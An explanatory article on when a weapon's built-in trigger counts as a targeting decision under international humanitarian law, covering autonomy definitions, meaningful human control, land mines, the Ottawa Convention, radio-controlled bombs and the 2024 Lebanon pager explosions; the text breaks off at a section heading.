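# Automatic triggers and autonomous targeting: when a weapon's built-in "decision" counts as a decision in law

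## What it means for a weapon to decide, and what the law asks of people

"Autonomous weapon" most commonly means a weapon that selects and attacks a target with no further human action once someone has activated it. States have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on particular kinds of arms, without agreeing on what the term covers. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "decide". International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, expects people to choose whom and what to attack. But weapons have long contained devices that respond to their surroundings when no person is acting, and soldiers, engineers and lawyers often say these devices decide things.

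A land mine explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. A homing missile, fired towards a stretch of sea, turns towards a radar echo that its seeker picks up on the way. A piece of malware spreads from computer to computer but runs its payload, the part that does the damage, only where it finds a certain software configuration. In all three cases, nobody acts at the moment of harm. It is equally natural to say that each weapon "selected" something and "attacked" it, or that a mechanism did what its designers had arranged.

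If a weapon's built-in response is only a mechanism, whoever laid, launched or released the weapon chose the target, and needed to know enough at that time to do so. If the response itself determines who or what gets hit, perhaps no person made that choice, even though the law assigns it to people.

### Sensor, target profile and trigger

An embedded decision is a response built into a weapon in advance, so that a set action follows if a set condition holds. It needs a sensor to measure something in the surroundings and a target profile, the description used to mark something as a target. A trigger releases force when the measurement fits the profile. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists measurable features including heat, weight, shape, speed, sound and electromagnetic signals. A profile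 might combine the infrared signature of one type of military vehicle with its speed and direction.

Let P be the set of sensor readings that fit the profile, and r the current reading. If r is in P, the weapon releases force; if not, it waits. Designers and users fix P and the action beforehand, but not which object will next produce a reading in P. A soldier and a farmer of the same weight give a pressure plate the same reading, so a person can fully understand a mine's rule without knowing whom the mine will kill.

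Whether the weapon hits the right targets therefore depends largely on how well P matches the targets that the user has in mind. The ICRC contrasts two weapons. One responds to the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of enemy submarine, and a merchant ship is unlikely to set it off. The other is meant for the converted utility trucks that enemy soldiers drive, but fleeing civilians drive similar trucks. The second weapon could therefore kill civilians even if it worked exactly as its makers intended.

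### Automatic and autonomous

An automatic weapon function follows a fixed, simple rule, so anyone who knows the rule can predict its response to a given input. People tend to reserve "autonomous" for systems that handle varied and untidy input, where the designers could not write out every response in advance. No sharp line separates the two. An engineer can add a second sensor to a pressure switch, then a timer, then a program that compares several signals, then an image classifier trained on thousands of photographs, and no single step obviously turns the automatic device into an autonomous one.

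For this reason many authors treat autonomy as a matter of degree, though they do not all measure the same thing. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in the American law and policy journal Just Security, bases the spectrum on how much control an operator has over the way a weapon identifies, follows and engages a target. The levels are usually described by the human's position relative to a "loop". A human "in the loop" must pick or approve the target, one "on the loop" watches and can halt the weapon, and one "out of the loop" does neither after activation.

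That scale measures how much is left for the person to do, not how sophisticated the machinery is. A pressure mine has about the simplest rule a weapon could have, yet no person picks its victim. A very elaborate image-recognition program may only display candidate targets and leave an operator to choose among them. The US military's categories are based on the human's role rather than the technology, according to a 2024 Congressional Research Service primer that Danzin reproduces for law students in *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*. On that approach, even a device described as "merely automatic" can perform autonomous targeting, which means selecting and attacking a target after activation with no further human action.

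Complexity still matters because it affects what the user can foresee. A mine's user at least knows the rule that sets it off. The ICRC singles out weapons whose workings are opaque, especially those that use machine learning and can change their behaviour after an attack has begun. A user who cannot understand, predict or explain what will set off such a weapon is close to what the ICRC calls "blind firing".

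### Two working definitions

No definition of an autonomous weapon binds all states. The ICRC and the US Department of Defense have each written one, and much of the debate starts from these two.

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to one or more targets without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors pick up information from the environment that matches a generalised target profile. The users therefore do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. Such weapons need not use artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, and also includes some loitering munitions (armed drones that wait over an area and then dive on a target) and the rapid-fire guns that defend warships against missiles.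 It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that someone has already defined, as well as software that only advises a human decision-maker.

The American wording is similar. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that sets US policy on autonomy in weapons, covers any system which, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon qualifies even if an operator supervises it and could override it. The wording dates from January 2023, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has since ordered an update within 90 days.

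The American definition is more precise when read alongside the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which is one intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense explains that such a group is a discrete one, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla. A model of tank does not count. So an officer who loads the description of a tank model into a weapon and sends it to search has supplied a target profile but has not, in the directive's sense, selected a target. The distinction matters well beyond American policy, because writing a description and picking out a particular object are different acts, and an embedded decision can come between them.

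The boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is less clear in use. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. An operator selected the formation, but it no longer exists as a group, and the directive's text does not settle whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. The department also defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do and a semi-autonomous one by what its users *intend* it to do. Some weapons now in service could operate without an operator's choice of target, although military policy requires one. The same hardware can therefore count as autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on orders.

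*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, points out that the American definition depends on what a system does, so it can cover software as well as physical weapons. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike them would meet the definition if no operator stood between the selection and the strike. CSIS wants the Pentagon to write this into the definition, because officials still tend to picture a drone when they read it.

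### The rules on attack

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified it, but the ICRC regards its core rules on attack as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

Most of these rules apply to "attacks", which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". When a gun crew shells an advancing column and the column shoots back, both are attacking, regardless of who started the fighting.

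It is clear when an attack with an ordinary rifle happens, but unclear with a weapon that stays live for hours and may strike several times. Lawyers disagree about whether each strike is an attack or the whole operation is one, and about whether the attack begins when someone switches the weapon on or when something sets it off. The ICRC considers each selection and engagement of a target a separate attack that begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a person can make the legal assessment. Under this reading, whoever activates the weapon has the heavy burden of judging in advance every strike that could follow, across the whole area and period, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee.

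Under the principle of distinction in Article 48, forces must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Article 51 applies this principle to the protection of civilians, who lose that protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank will nearly always meet this test, but a civilian van that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front meets it only while the army has it.

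People are harder still to classify. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he wants to sell them for personal gain, but if he means to help the enemy, he may be taking a direct part in hostilities and becomes a lawful target while he does so. The difference is his intent, which no sensor measures. The law also forbids attacking a soldier who is surrendering, but a soldier who bends to put down a rifle may move much like one who is about to raise it. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the protocol requires that they be treated as one.

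Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that they cannot direct at one or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Suppose a commander activates a weapon against enemy troop carriers in a district where ordinary buses could be expected to match its target profile. On the ICRC's reading, the attack is indiscriminate even if the commander wants to hit only troop carriers, because buses will also set off the weapon. Activating it without finding out whether buses match the profile would be no better.

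The same article contains the rule of proportionality. An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the attacker should expect harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A tank in an empty field and the same tank outside a school at the end of lessons fit the same target profile, but an attack outside the school would be expected to harm more civilians. The military advantage can also change with time, since destroying a bridge may matter greatly before an armoured column crosses it and hardly at all afterwards. There is no set formula for weighing harm against advantage, and the person who plans the attack has to weigh them with the information available beforehand.

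Article 57 turns these prohibitions into duties for "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if the harm would be excessive. If it later becomes clear that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive, the attack must stop. For example, an artillery commander who wants to destroy an ammunition depot would check recent images of the site, perhaps choose a smaller shell or wait until the neighbouring workshop closes, and call off the attack on learning that families had taken shelter inside.

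Somebody must be able to perform each of these duties. A machine may carry out steps that resemble them, such as comparing a heat pattern with that of an armoured vehicle, but the ICRC insists that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgment. Lawyers differ on how far a programmer or commander can fulfil this duty in advance through the way they set up the weapon.

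The rules allow for the person being wrong. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls commanding a US Ranger platoon during a long firefight in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was close, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. He now argues that people should keep the lethal decision in close ground combat, though he allows that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude. His story is weak evidence that people judge better than machines, and he concedes that software might have flagged the contradictions he missed. But it clearly shows a decision in the ordinary legal sense, because an identifiable person weighed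 reports about one place at one time, gave an order and answered for it.

### Meaningful human control

In 2013 Article 36, a small British organisation, proposed the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to describe what autonomy in weapons might take away. The group is named after the provision of Additional Protocol I that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Campaigners, researchers and a number of governments adopted the phrase, often meaning different things by it.

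Article 36 set out its reasoning in a 2016 paper by its managing partner, Richard Moyes, for a CCW meeting of experts in Geneva. The argument starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer signals it, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any real sense. Article 36 concludes that there must be some human control and that it must pass a threshold. The group uses the word "meaningful" to mark that threshold and left states to negotiate exactly where it lies.

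The paper names four things that control depends on. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent enough for its users to understand. The users need accurate information about the result they want, the weapon (including which objects will fit its profile) and the place where it will operate. Someone must exercise judgement and act in good time, with a chance to intervene later. Finally, a framework of accountability must cover the commander as well as those who build and maintain the system and supply the information.

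Time and space matter to all four. Article 36 argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a weapon that operates by itself over a larger area or for longer is less predictable and so less under control. People and vehicles come and go, and the commander's own aims may change after launch. Complexity matters because a user may understand a wide expanse of sea better than a few streets. The argument does not set a maximum number of hours or square kilometres.

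The words "individual attacks" in the original phrase matter because, if a state could treat a week of autonomous strikes across a province as one attack, a single approval at the start would satisfy the rules on paper without anyone having assessed any particular strike. Article 36 saw a danger that autonomy would stretch the idea of an attack in this way until human legal judgement meant very little. The ICRC's reading, under which every engagement is a separate attack, prevents a state from grouping strikes like this, but it still lets one person make all the assessments when the weapon is activated.

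Critics complained from early on that "meaningful" is vague. The group replied that any adjective would be vague until states worked out what it required, and that "meaningful" at least expresses a general principle, whereas "appropriate" shifts with the context. The United States likes "appropriate" for that flexibility. Its directive requires weapons to be designed so that their users can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government explained in a 2018 paper, in a passage that Danzin includes, that no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon, domain and type of warfare, or even every function within one weapon. According to the same collection, judgement can consist of decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control.

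This argument has some force, since a sailor with seconds to stop a missile cannot deliberate like a planner with two days. But a standard that varies with everything sets no evident minimum, and a military could describe almost any level of involvement as appropriate to the case. "Meaningful" at least rules out someone pressing a button without understanding what they are doing. "Judgement" and "control" also differ. A commander can complete a judgement before launch and then walk away, whereas control suggests some continuing hold on what happens, or at least limits tight enough to have the same effect. Neither camp assigns responsibility to the machine. According to a statement of the US position in NOTUS's news report *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the operator and the chain of command answer for the lawful use of an AI tool, and responsibility does not lie "within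 the software itself".

### Five questions for any weapon

Whether a person chose the target in the legally required sense depends on facts that differ between weapons. The same five questions can identify those facts for both a mine and a computer program.

A weapon may release force in response to a person's order, a footstep, a radar echo or a particular file on a computer. When a person orders the release, the choice and the harm are close together. In the other cases, something in the surroundings meets a condition set in advance, and the user may be miles away or asleep.

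It matters who set the target profile and how narrowly they defined it. An engineer may have written it years before the war, or an officer on the morning of the attack. The weapon has almost nothing left to determine when the profile fits only one known ship, and a great deal when it fits any heavy vehicle.

It matters how long the weapon stays live and over what area. The facts on which the user relied have little time to change during a one-minute flight, but they may all change over a month.

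Distinction and proportionality both depend on what the user could know about what the weapon would hit. That knowledge depends on the surroundings as much as on the device, since a user may completely understand the rule that triggers the weapon and have no idea who will come down the road.

The duty in Article 57 to call off an attack has little practical effect unless someone notices that the situation has changed, has time to act and has a working link to the weapon.

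The answers can conflict. A weapon that nobody can recall may still be under tight control if its target profile fits a single object and it flies for only a minute. An operator at the switch may have hardly any control if they cannot tell what the weapon is about to strike.

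## The land mine: a detonator set off by whoever steps on it

A pressure mine has one input, the load on its plate, and one response, which is to explode. If the load is large enough, the plate gives way and the movement sets off the explosive. The target profile P is therefore every load reading r that is at least some threshold T. Below T, the mine does nothing.

According to published figures, a load of roughly 9 to 16 kilograms sets off the M14, a small American anti-personnel mine from the 1950s. An infantryman with his equipment may weigh 100 kilograms, a farmer 70 and a six-year-old child about 20, so any of them can trigger it. A higher threshold might spare the child, but no threshold can separate soldiers from adult civilians, because their weights overlap almost completely. Measuring weight more accurately would not help either, because a person's legal status depends on which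 side they belong to and what they are doing.

In July 2023, the US Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced a revised manual that describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A pressure plate cannot apply this presumption because it responds to anyone heavy enough. Any information that separates soldiers from civilians has to come from the person who lays the mine, and it is mostly about the place. The same mine would probably kill a soldier on a track that only enemy patrols use and a villager beside a village well.

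People have long complained that such weapons kill indiscriminately. In the Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS* (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems), Major Bryan Jack, a US Army legal adviser, credits the first mines of this kind to an American officer, Gabriel Rains. Rains buried artillery shells fitted with pressure caps, first while fighting Native Americans in the 1840s and then against Union troops in the Civil War. The Union general William T. Sherman called their use "not war, but murder".

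The five questions have fairly bleak answers for a basic pressure mine. The victim releases the force. A designer set the target profile years earlier, and nearly every human being fits it. Each mine covers only a footstep of ground, but it may stay live for decades, and an army may lay thousands. The user knows exactly what sets off the mine but has little idea who will walk there next year. Nobody can call off the explosion without finding and clearing the mine.

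### Sensors that rule out more targets

The simplest anti-vehicle mine keeps the plate and raises the threshold, so a person can usually walk over it safely, but a tractor or a bus can still set it off. Other mines use magnetic sensors, which respond when a large mass of steel disturbs the surrounding magnetic field, or seismic sensors, which respond to ground vibration. Designers can require two signals together, and each extra condition shrinks P. None of these sensors measures who owns the vehicle or what it is carrying.

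In *An Ethical Mine Field?* (2024), Frank Sauer, a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich, describes the PARM, a German mine from the Cold War that stands beside a road and fires an armour-piercing warhead horizontally. Its sensor is a thin fibre-optic cable that registers pressure. A car can cross the cable without firing the weapon, but a tank squeezes it enough to set it off. Sauer concedes that a heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre might do the same. The PARM deactivates itself after a period, but nobody can switch it off remotely.

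At sea, the US Navy's CAPTOR mine (short for "encapsulated torpedo") was much more selective. Crews anchored the capsule in deep water, where its sensors picked up the sounds of passing vessels. When the signal fitted a submarine, the capsule released a homing torpedo. The designers meant it to ignore surface ships, so a freighter could pass overhead. Because civilians rarely travel by submarine, the sound of one is far better evidence of a military target than weight on a land mine is. The submarine might still be neutral or friendly, and the user had to allow for that when choosing where to put the weapon. The torpedo also enlarged the area at risk, since a target did not have to touch the mine.

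Another way to improve discrimination is to keep the crude sensor but have a person decide whether to fire. American forces in Iraq had a system called Matrix, which let a soldier set off mines by radio from a laptop. Defense Industry Daily's *Along Came A Spider* describes its successor, Spider, which has up to 63 control units, each with up to six canisters and a set of tripwires. When someone touches a wire, the unit sends an encrypted signal to an operator, who may be more than a kilometre away and who decides whether to fire. The operator can also load non-lethal canisters or deactivate a unit, and a unit cannot go off once its battery fails.

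How much this improves the choice of target depends on what the operator can see. A tripwire signal means only that something has touched a wire. Without a camera, lookout or clear view of the spot, the signal gives the operator about as much information as a pressure plate would, and firing on it alone is close to the empty button-pressing that Article 36 had in mind. In Spider's "battle override" mode, a touch on the wire fires the canisters automatically, so the weapon is again a mine set off by its victim.

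Keeping a person involved also takes money and effort. Defense Industry Daily, using 2004 figures, put the price of Spider at about $2,250 per munition. Pentagon testers found in 2010 that the system was not reliable enough and that soldiers lost the skill to use it without regular practice. A platoon running 20 units for 60 hours could use 86 disposable batteries, costing $2,400. An ordinary mine needs no trained operator or batteries once it is in the ground, which is much of its appeal to an army short of people.

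### Does a mine select its target?

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon require that it "select" and engage targets, so whether a mine qualifies depends on what "select" means. In an article from the Future of Life Institute, a research and campaign group, the political scientist Heather Roff asked, "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?"

Two American law professors and a former head of the Israeli military's international law department considered whether mines are autonomous weapons in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014). They wrote that many land and sea mines "could be thought of as autonomous" because, once deployed, they detonate on contact or on other signals associated with targets. In their view, mines fit the definition of an autonomous weapon if "select" means only "triggered", but may not if it means "selection among"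 targets. They then set mines aside and concentrated on weapons designed to choose among several possible targets.

Several official bodies take the broader reading. The ICRC calls mines that a victim detonates "rudimentary autonomous weapons", but does not use the term for mines that a soldier detonates by command. According to the Lieber Institute essay, section 6.5.9 of the US Law of War Manual also describes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because they work without an operator's input once emplaced. The UN disarmament office's explanatory page, *What are LAWS?*, lists anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines among weapons with autonomous functions. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy, however, does not cover mines, as the text in Danzin shows.

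Sauer disagrees about the simplest mines. He thinks a tripwire mine is only ever off or on, so it selects nothing and has no autonomy in its critical functions. He does grant a crude autonomy to anti-tank mines whose sensors select targets. This distinction seems intuitively right, because a tripwire mine goes off no matter who trips it, while an anti-tank mine such as PARM doesn't fire at a passing car.

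But the line is hard to draw from the mechanism alone. PARM fires when the pressure on its cable passes a threshold, and the M14's plate works in much the same way. The difference is that PARM's threshold separates ordinary cars from tanks, a distinction that matters in law, whereas the M14's separates small animals from people. "Selection" in Sauer's sense therefore seems to describe how well a profile fits the intended targets, not a different kind of device.

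The label also doesn't settle who is responsible. Calling a mine autonomous describes how it releases force, and the ICRC combines that description with the view that a human always decides to launch a weapon and carry out the attack. Someone who thinks a mine merely reacts would hold the same person responsible, because somebody had to arrange the reaction. On both accounts, the person who laid the mine chose where to put it and what would set it off, but nobody chose the particular victim.

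Calling mines autonomous weapons matters more for policy. If the label is right, states have been regulating such weapons for over a century, and the ICRC uses that history to argue for a new treaty. Jack accepts the label but argues that more capable weapons do not need rules as elaborate as those on mines, because the existing law of war already governs them.

### When the attack takes place

Suppose a brigade commander approves a minefield in March. Engineers lay the mines and arm them two days later, and in October a truck sets one off. The law requires a judgment about the target and the expected civilian harm, but several of these moments could count as the attack, and whose conduct is examined depends on which one is chosen.

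The explosion in October is the obvious candidate for the attack, since an attack is an act of violence and burying a mine is not violent in any ordinary sense. October is also when it becomes clear whether the truck carried soldiers or vegetables. But nobody is making a decision in October. If the attack happened only then, the duties of "those who plan or decide upon an attack" would apply when no such person was present.

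The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I records a general feeling among the delegates who negotiated the treaty that there is an attack whenever a mine directly endangers a person. On that view, the attack can occur before the explosion, but its timing still depends on someone coming near.

The ICRC takes activation as its starting point and finds support in Amended Protocol II, the 1996 version of the CCW's protocol on mines, which applies several rules normally attached to attacks when mines are placed. The protocol defines indiscriminate use as "placement" that, for example, is not directed against a military objective or may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. It also requires effective advance warning of any placement that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. Precautions must take account of the effect on local civilians for the whole life of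 the minefield. A brigade commander who places mines in March must therefore consider their effect on civilians in October, and a tribunal would examine what the commander could reasonably have foreseen in March.

A hand-laid mine is usually armed so soon after it is laid that it hardly matters which act counts as the attack. With newer systems it can matter. If engineers lay a remotely controlled minefield on Monday but nobody switches it on until Wednesday, the ICRC's test suggests that the attack happens on Wednesday and that whoever ordered the activation made the decision. In its normal mode, Spider still needs a human command to fire when someone touches the wire. The attack then happens when the operator gives the command, and the operator's judgment is open to scrutiny. In override mode, the decisive act is someone's earlier choice of that setting.

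When the attack ends also affects what the commander must do after laying the mines. Suppose the commander learns in June that refugees have started to cross the field. The duty in Article 57 to cancel or suspend an attack applies only if the attack that began in March is still under way, and not if it was complete once the mines were laid. The ICRC's reading supports treating the attack as still under way, and it would be odd to let a commander ignore the refugees because the mines were already laid.

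 With mines that nobody can switch off, suspending the attack in practice means warning people, fencing the ground or clearing it.

### Rules on mines, and a ban defined by the trigger

The first automatic mines that states regulated were sea mines. The ICRC traces the rules to a 1907 Hague convention on submarine contact mines. Some of its provisions require mines to become harmless when their user loses control of them, and an unanchored mine must do so within an hour. The negotiators limited how long the trigger could operate without anyone in charge, but did not restrict the trigger itself.

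Amended Protocol II applies a similar approach on land and also covers booby-traps and certain other devices. It replaced a 1980 text that states soon found too weak. Armies must record where they lay mines so that someone can later warn civilians and clear the ground. Anti-personnel mines without a self-destruct mechanism must lie inside a marked area that military personnel monitor, with fencing or similar means to keep civilians out. The United States ratified the protocol in 1999, according to the American legal publication Lawfare.

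The rules are stricter for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and a back-up feature must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. These limits greatly shorten the period that a commander has to foresee, but a mine that is still live cannot distinguish a soldier from a child.

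For most states this was not enough. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines designed to be exploded by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Amended Protocol II has a similar definition but covers only mines "primarily" designed to work that way. The Ottawa negotiators dropped the word "primarily", which had left room to argue about whether the definition covered mines with more than one purpose.

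The ban therefore depends on how a mine goes off. A soldier may fire a directional fragmentation mine by command, but may not rig the same mine to a tripwire. The United States never joined the convention, but Defense Industry Daily points out that Spider's override mode would be a problem under it for the same reason. Even a device that could perfectly identify enemy soldiers would be banned if their presence set it off.

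The ban does not cover anti-vehicle mines. Sauer writes that this exemption applies only if they lack anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tampers with the mine. The convention's wording is more permissive, because an anti-vehicle mine does not become an anti-personnel mine merely by having such a device. Campaigners and some governments argue that the ban still applies if the device is so sensitive that an innocent touch would set it off.

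### The return of mines to Europe

The convention had 164 member states in 2024, according to Sauer. Russia's war against Ukraine has since led several of Russia's neighbours to leave. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February 2026. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the convention, which the text does not provide for. A state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the conflict ends.

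The five that left remain bound by Amended Protocol II, so they may use anti-personnel mines again but must record, mark and monitor them as the protocol requires. Jack takes the moves towards withdrawal as proof that a weapon's usefulness can outweigh humanitarian limits. The ICRC acknowledges that military powers are reluctant to give up mines before their potential adversaries do, but it credits the convention with a vast fall in the number of victims. The withdrawals show that the ban is politically fragile, but they are no evidence that pressure plates have become better at distinguishing between people.

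Better sensors could make anti-vehicle mines more discriminating without breaching the Ottawa ban. Sauer starts with Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive, which dense Russian minefields helped to stop. He expects European armies to lay anti-vehicle mines regardless of objections, and asks whether AI could make the mines safer. His hypothetical new PARM would keep the pressure cable and add a camera, a heat sensor and a microphone. It would fire only at something as heavy as a main battle tank that also looked, sounded and gave off heat like a Russian T-72. Operators could switch it on and off over an encrypted network.

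The logic is sound as long as every condition must hold. If P₁ is the set of readings that satisfy the cable, and P₂, P₃ and P₄ are those that satisfy the other sensors, the new profile is the intersection P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ P₃ ∩ P₄. This contains nothing outside P₁, so the extra sensors cannot make the mine fire at a truck that the old one would have spared. But the new mine will miss more real tanks, for instance when mud or camouflage hides their shape. An army that dislikes those misses may be tempted to accept three matches out of four, or to drop the cable and rely on the camera. Either change removes the guarantee. Sauer himself worries that an enemy could trick a mine with only computer vision into firing at a minivan.

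He also asks what error rate would be acceptable, one in a million or one in ten million. The answer depends on the number of opportunities for error. If a thousand mines each encountered a hundred civilian vehicles a day, an error rate of one in a million per encounter would produce a wrongful explosion about every ten days. If fences kept out all but one stray vehicle a day across the whole field, the same rate would produce one about every 2,700 years. Both estimates assume that errors occur at random, which they would not if someone had poisoned the training data or was deceiving the sensors.

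None of the sensors can detect certain legally relevant facts. Both armies in Ukraine drive T-72s, so even a perfect match does not establish whose tank it is. It also does not show whether the crew is trying to surrender or a column of refugees is passing alongside. A remote switch helps only if someone is watching and the link works. Sauer leaves open whether a mine that loses contact should disable itself. The ICRC holds that a sensor-based fuse does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions.

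The two sides also compare the new mine with different alternatives. Sauer compares it with the old PARM, which armies may already use lawfully, and finds a narrower profile and an off switch to be clear improvements. The ICRC asks what else the attacker could feasibly have used. If a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike would reduce civilian harm, the rules on precautions may require it. A mine that an operator fires after looking at the road might be feasible on a short stretch of front with enough soldiers and a secure link. It might not be feasible along hundreds of kilometres of border under jamming, and Sauer's comparison would then be more relevant.

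## The radio-controlled bomb: a receiver that passes on a human order

A mine explodes under whoever steps on it. A radio-controlled bomb can hold the same explosive, but it is designed to explode when a person sends a signal. Armed groups often make or adapt such bombs themselves, and these are usually called improvised explosive devices, or IEDs.

The receiver compares the signal from its antenna with the one it is set to recognise, and closes an electrical circuit if they match. In the earlier notation, r is the incoming radio signal and P is the set of signals that count as the command. P contains no description of a person, a vehicle or a place, so the receiver detects only whether an order has arrived. It would respond in the same way whether a tank, a school bus or nothing was above it.

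In a victim-operated IED, such as one with a tripwire, P describes something the victim does. Someone who fires a bomb by radio chooses the moment and usually the victim too. The *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) explains that the group that placed a command-fired device keeps full control of it until it explodes. The main drawback is that someone able to fire it has to keep watching.

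The choice of victim depends on how well the firer can watch the road. A firer who can see it may let a bus pass and wait for the army lorry behind it. One who fires on a vague report of movement knows little more than a Spider operator who has only a tripwire signal.

### Jamming and stray signals

The receiver can fail in two ways. Jamming may block the command, so that the bomb does not explode when the firer wants it to. This may save lives at the time, but it leaves a live bomb in the ground. GICHD warns that a spurious signal may also set off the bomb when nobody has given an order.

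If a stray signal detonates a bomb beside a market, no one chose that moment or those victims. The last human decision was to arm the bomb and leave it there, so a command-fired weapon has behaved much like a mine. Article 3 of Amended Protocol II makes each party to a conflict responsible for all the mines, booby-traps and other devices it employs, and requires it to clear, remove, destroy or maintain them. The party is responsible even if no one sent the command. Since interference is a known risk, whoever places the bomb should take it into account when choosing the spot.

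Criminal guilt is much harder to establish. The protocol requires states to punish people who "wilfully" kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules. Brian Finucane, a former US State Department lawyer, writes in Just Security's *Article 7(2) of Amended Protocol II on Conventional Weapons* that Israel and the United States both read this requirement narrowly when they joined. On their reading, the accused must have intended to kill or seriously injure a civilian and known, or had reason to know, that the victim was one. An army or armed group could therefore be responsible for an accidental explosion without any individual being guilty of this offence.

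An enemy may also deliberately send a signal to set the bomb off early. That person then chooses the moment, and if they can see villagers nearby, they seem to have their own duty to take precautions. The group that planted the bomb remains responsible for planting it.

### A law arranged by trigger

Amended Protocol II sorts weapons largely by how they go off. A mine explodes because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. A booby-trap "functions unexpectedly" when someone disturbs or approaches an apparently harmless object, or does something that seems safe, such as opening a door. "Other devices" are munitions placed by hand and set off manually, by remote control, or automatically after a lapse of time. The original 1980 definition of "other devices", as published by the ICRC, mentioned only remote control and the lapse of time. The 1996 version added manual firing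 and named IEDs.

The same explosive charge can thus belong to any of these categories. It is a mine when it sits under a pressure plate, a booby-trap when it is wired to a cupboard door, and an "other device" when a soldier places it by hand and fits it with a radio receiver or a clock.

The last legal category groups weapons by what sets them off, though their users know very different amounts about the target. A person watching the road with a radio trigger can judge the scene a second before the explosion. Someone who sets a clock for noon tomorrow has to guess who will be there, and in that respect is closer to a person laying a mine.

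### The explosions in Lebanon

On the afternoon of 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon and in parts of Syria. Hundreds of walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Most of the devices belonged to people connected with Hezbollah, the Lebanese political movement and armed group, which had been exchanging fire with Israel for almost a year.

Israel did not acknowledge the operation at first, but Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu confirmed in November 2024 that Israel was responsible. He claimed responsibility again in a video on the second anniversary, the Lebanese news site Saida Online (2026) reported. Four days later, Iran indicted seven senior Israeli figures and operatives, according to the state broadcaster PressTV's *Iran issues indictment against Israeli figures over Hezbollah pager explosions* (2026).

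Hezbollah had ordered about 5,000 of the pagers, and roughly 3,000 exploded. The second wave of explosions was smaller but killed more people. Lebanon's health ministry counted 37 dead over the two days, including two children, and more than 3,400 injured, according to the UN record of a Security Council meeting that week. The Lebanese government later raised the death toll to 42, including at least 12 civilians.

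The number of fighters among the injured is much less clear. An unnamed Hezbollah official said that injuries had put 1,500 fighters out of action. That would be less than half of the ministry's total, though the official may not have counted fighters with slight wounds. Lebanon's foreign minister said that most people carrying the pagers were civilians such as administrators. Both had reasons to slant their accounts.

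The pagers had a more complicated trigger than an ordinary radio-controlled bomb. In Articles of War's *Well, it Depends* (2024), the Israeli international law professors Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany summarise early press reports that a coded message first armed the hidden charge. The charge then exploded either when the holder pressed two buttons to read the message or when a second signal arrived. According to the Associated Press (2024), the pagers would explode even if the holder pressed nothing. A person in Israel therefore gave the order, but many victims may have completed the sequence themselves by pressing the buttons.

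### Who would be holding the pager

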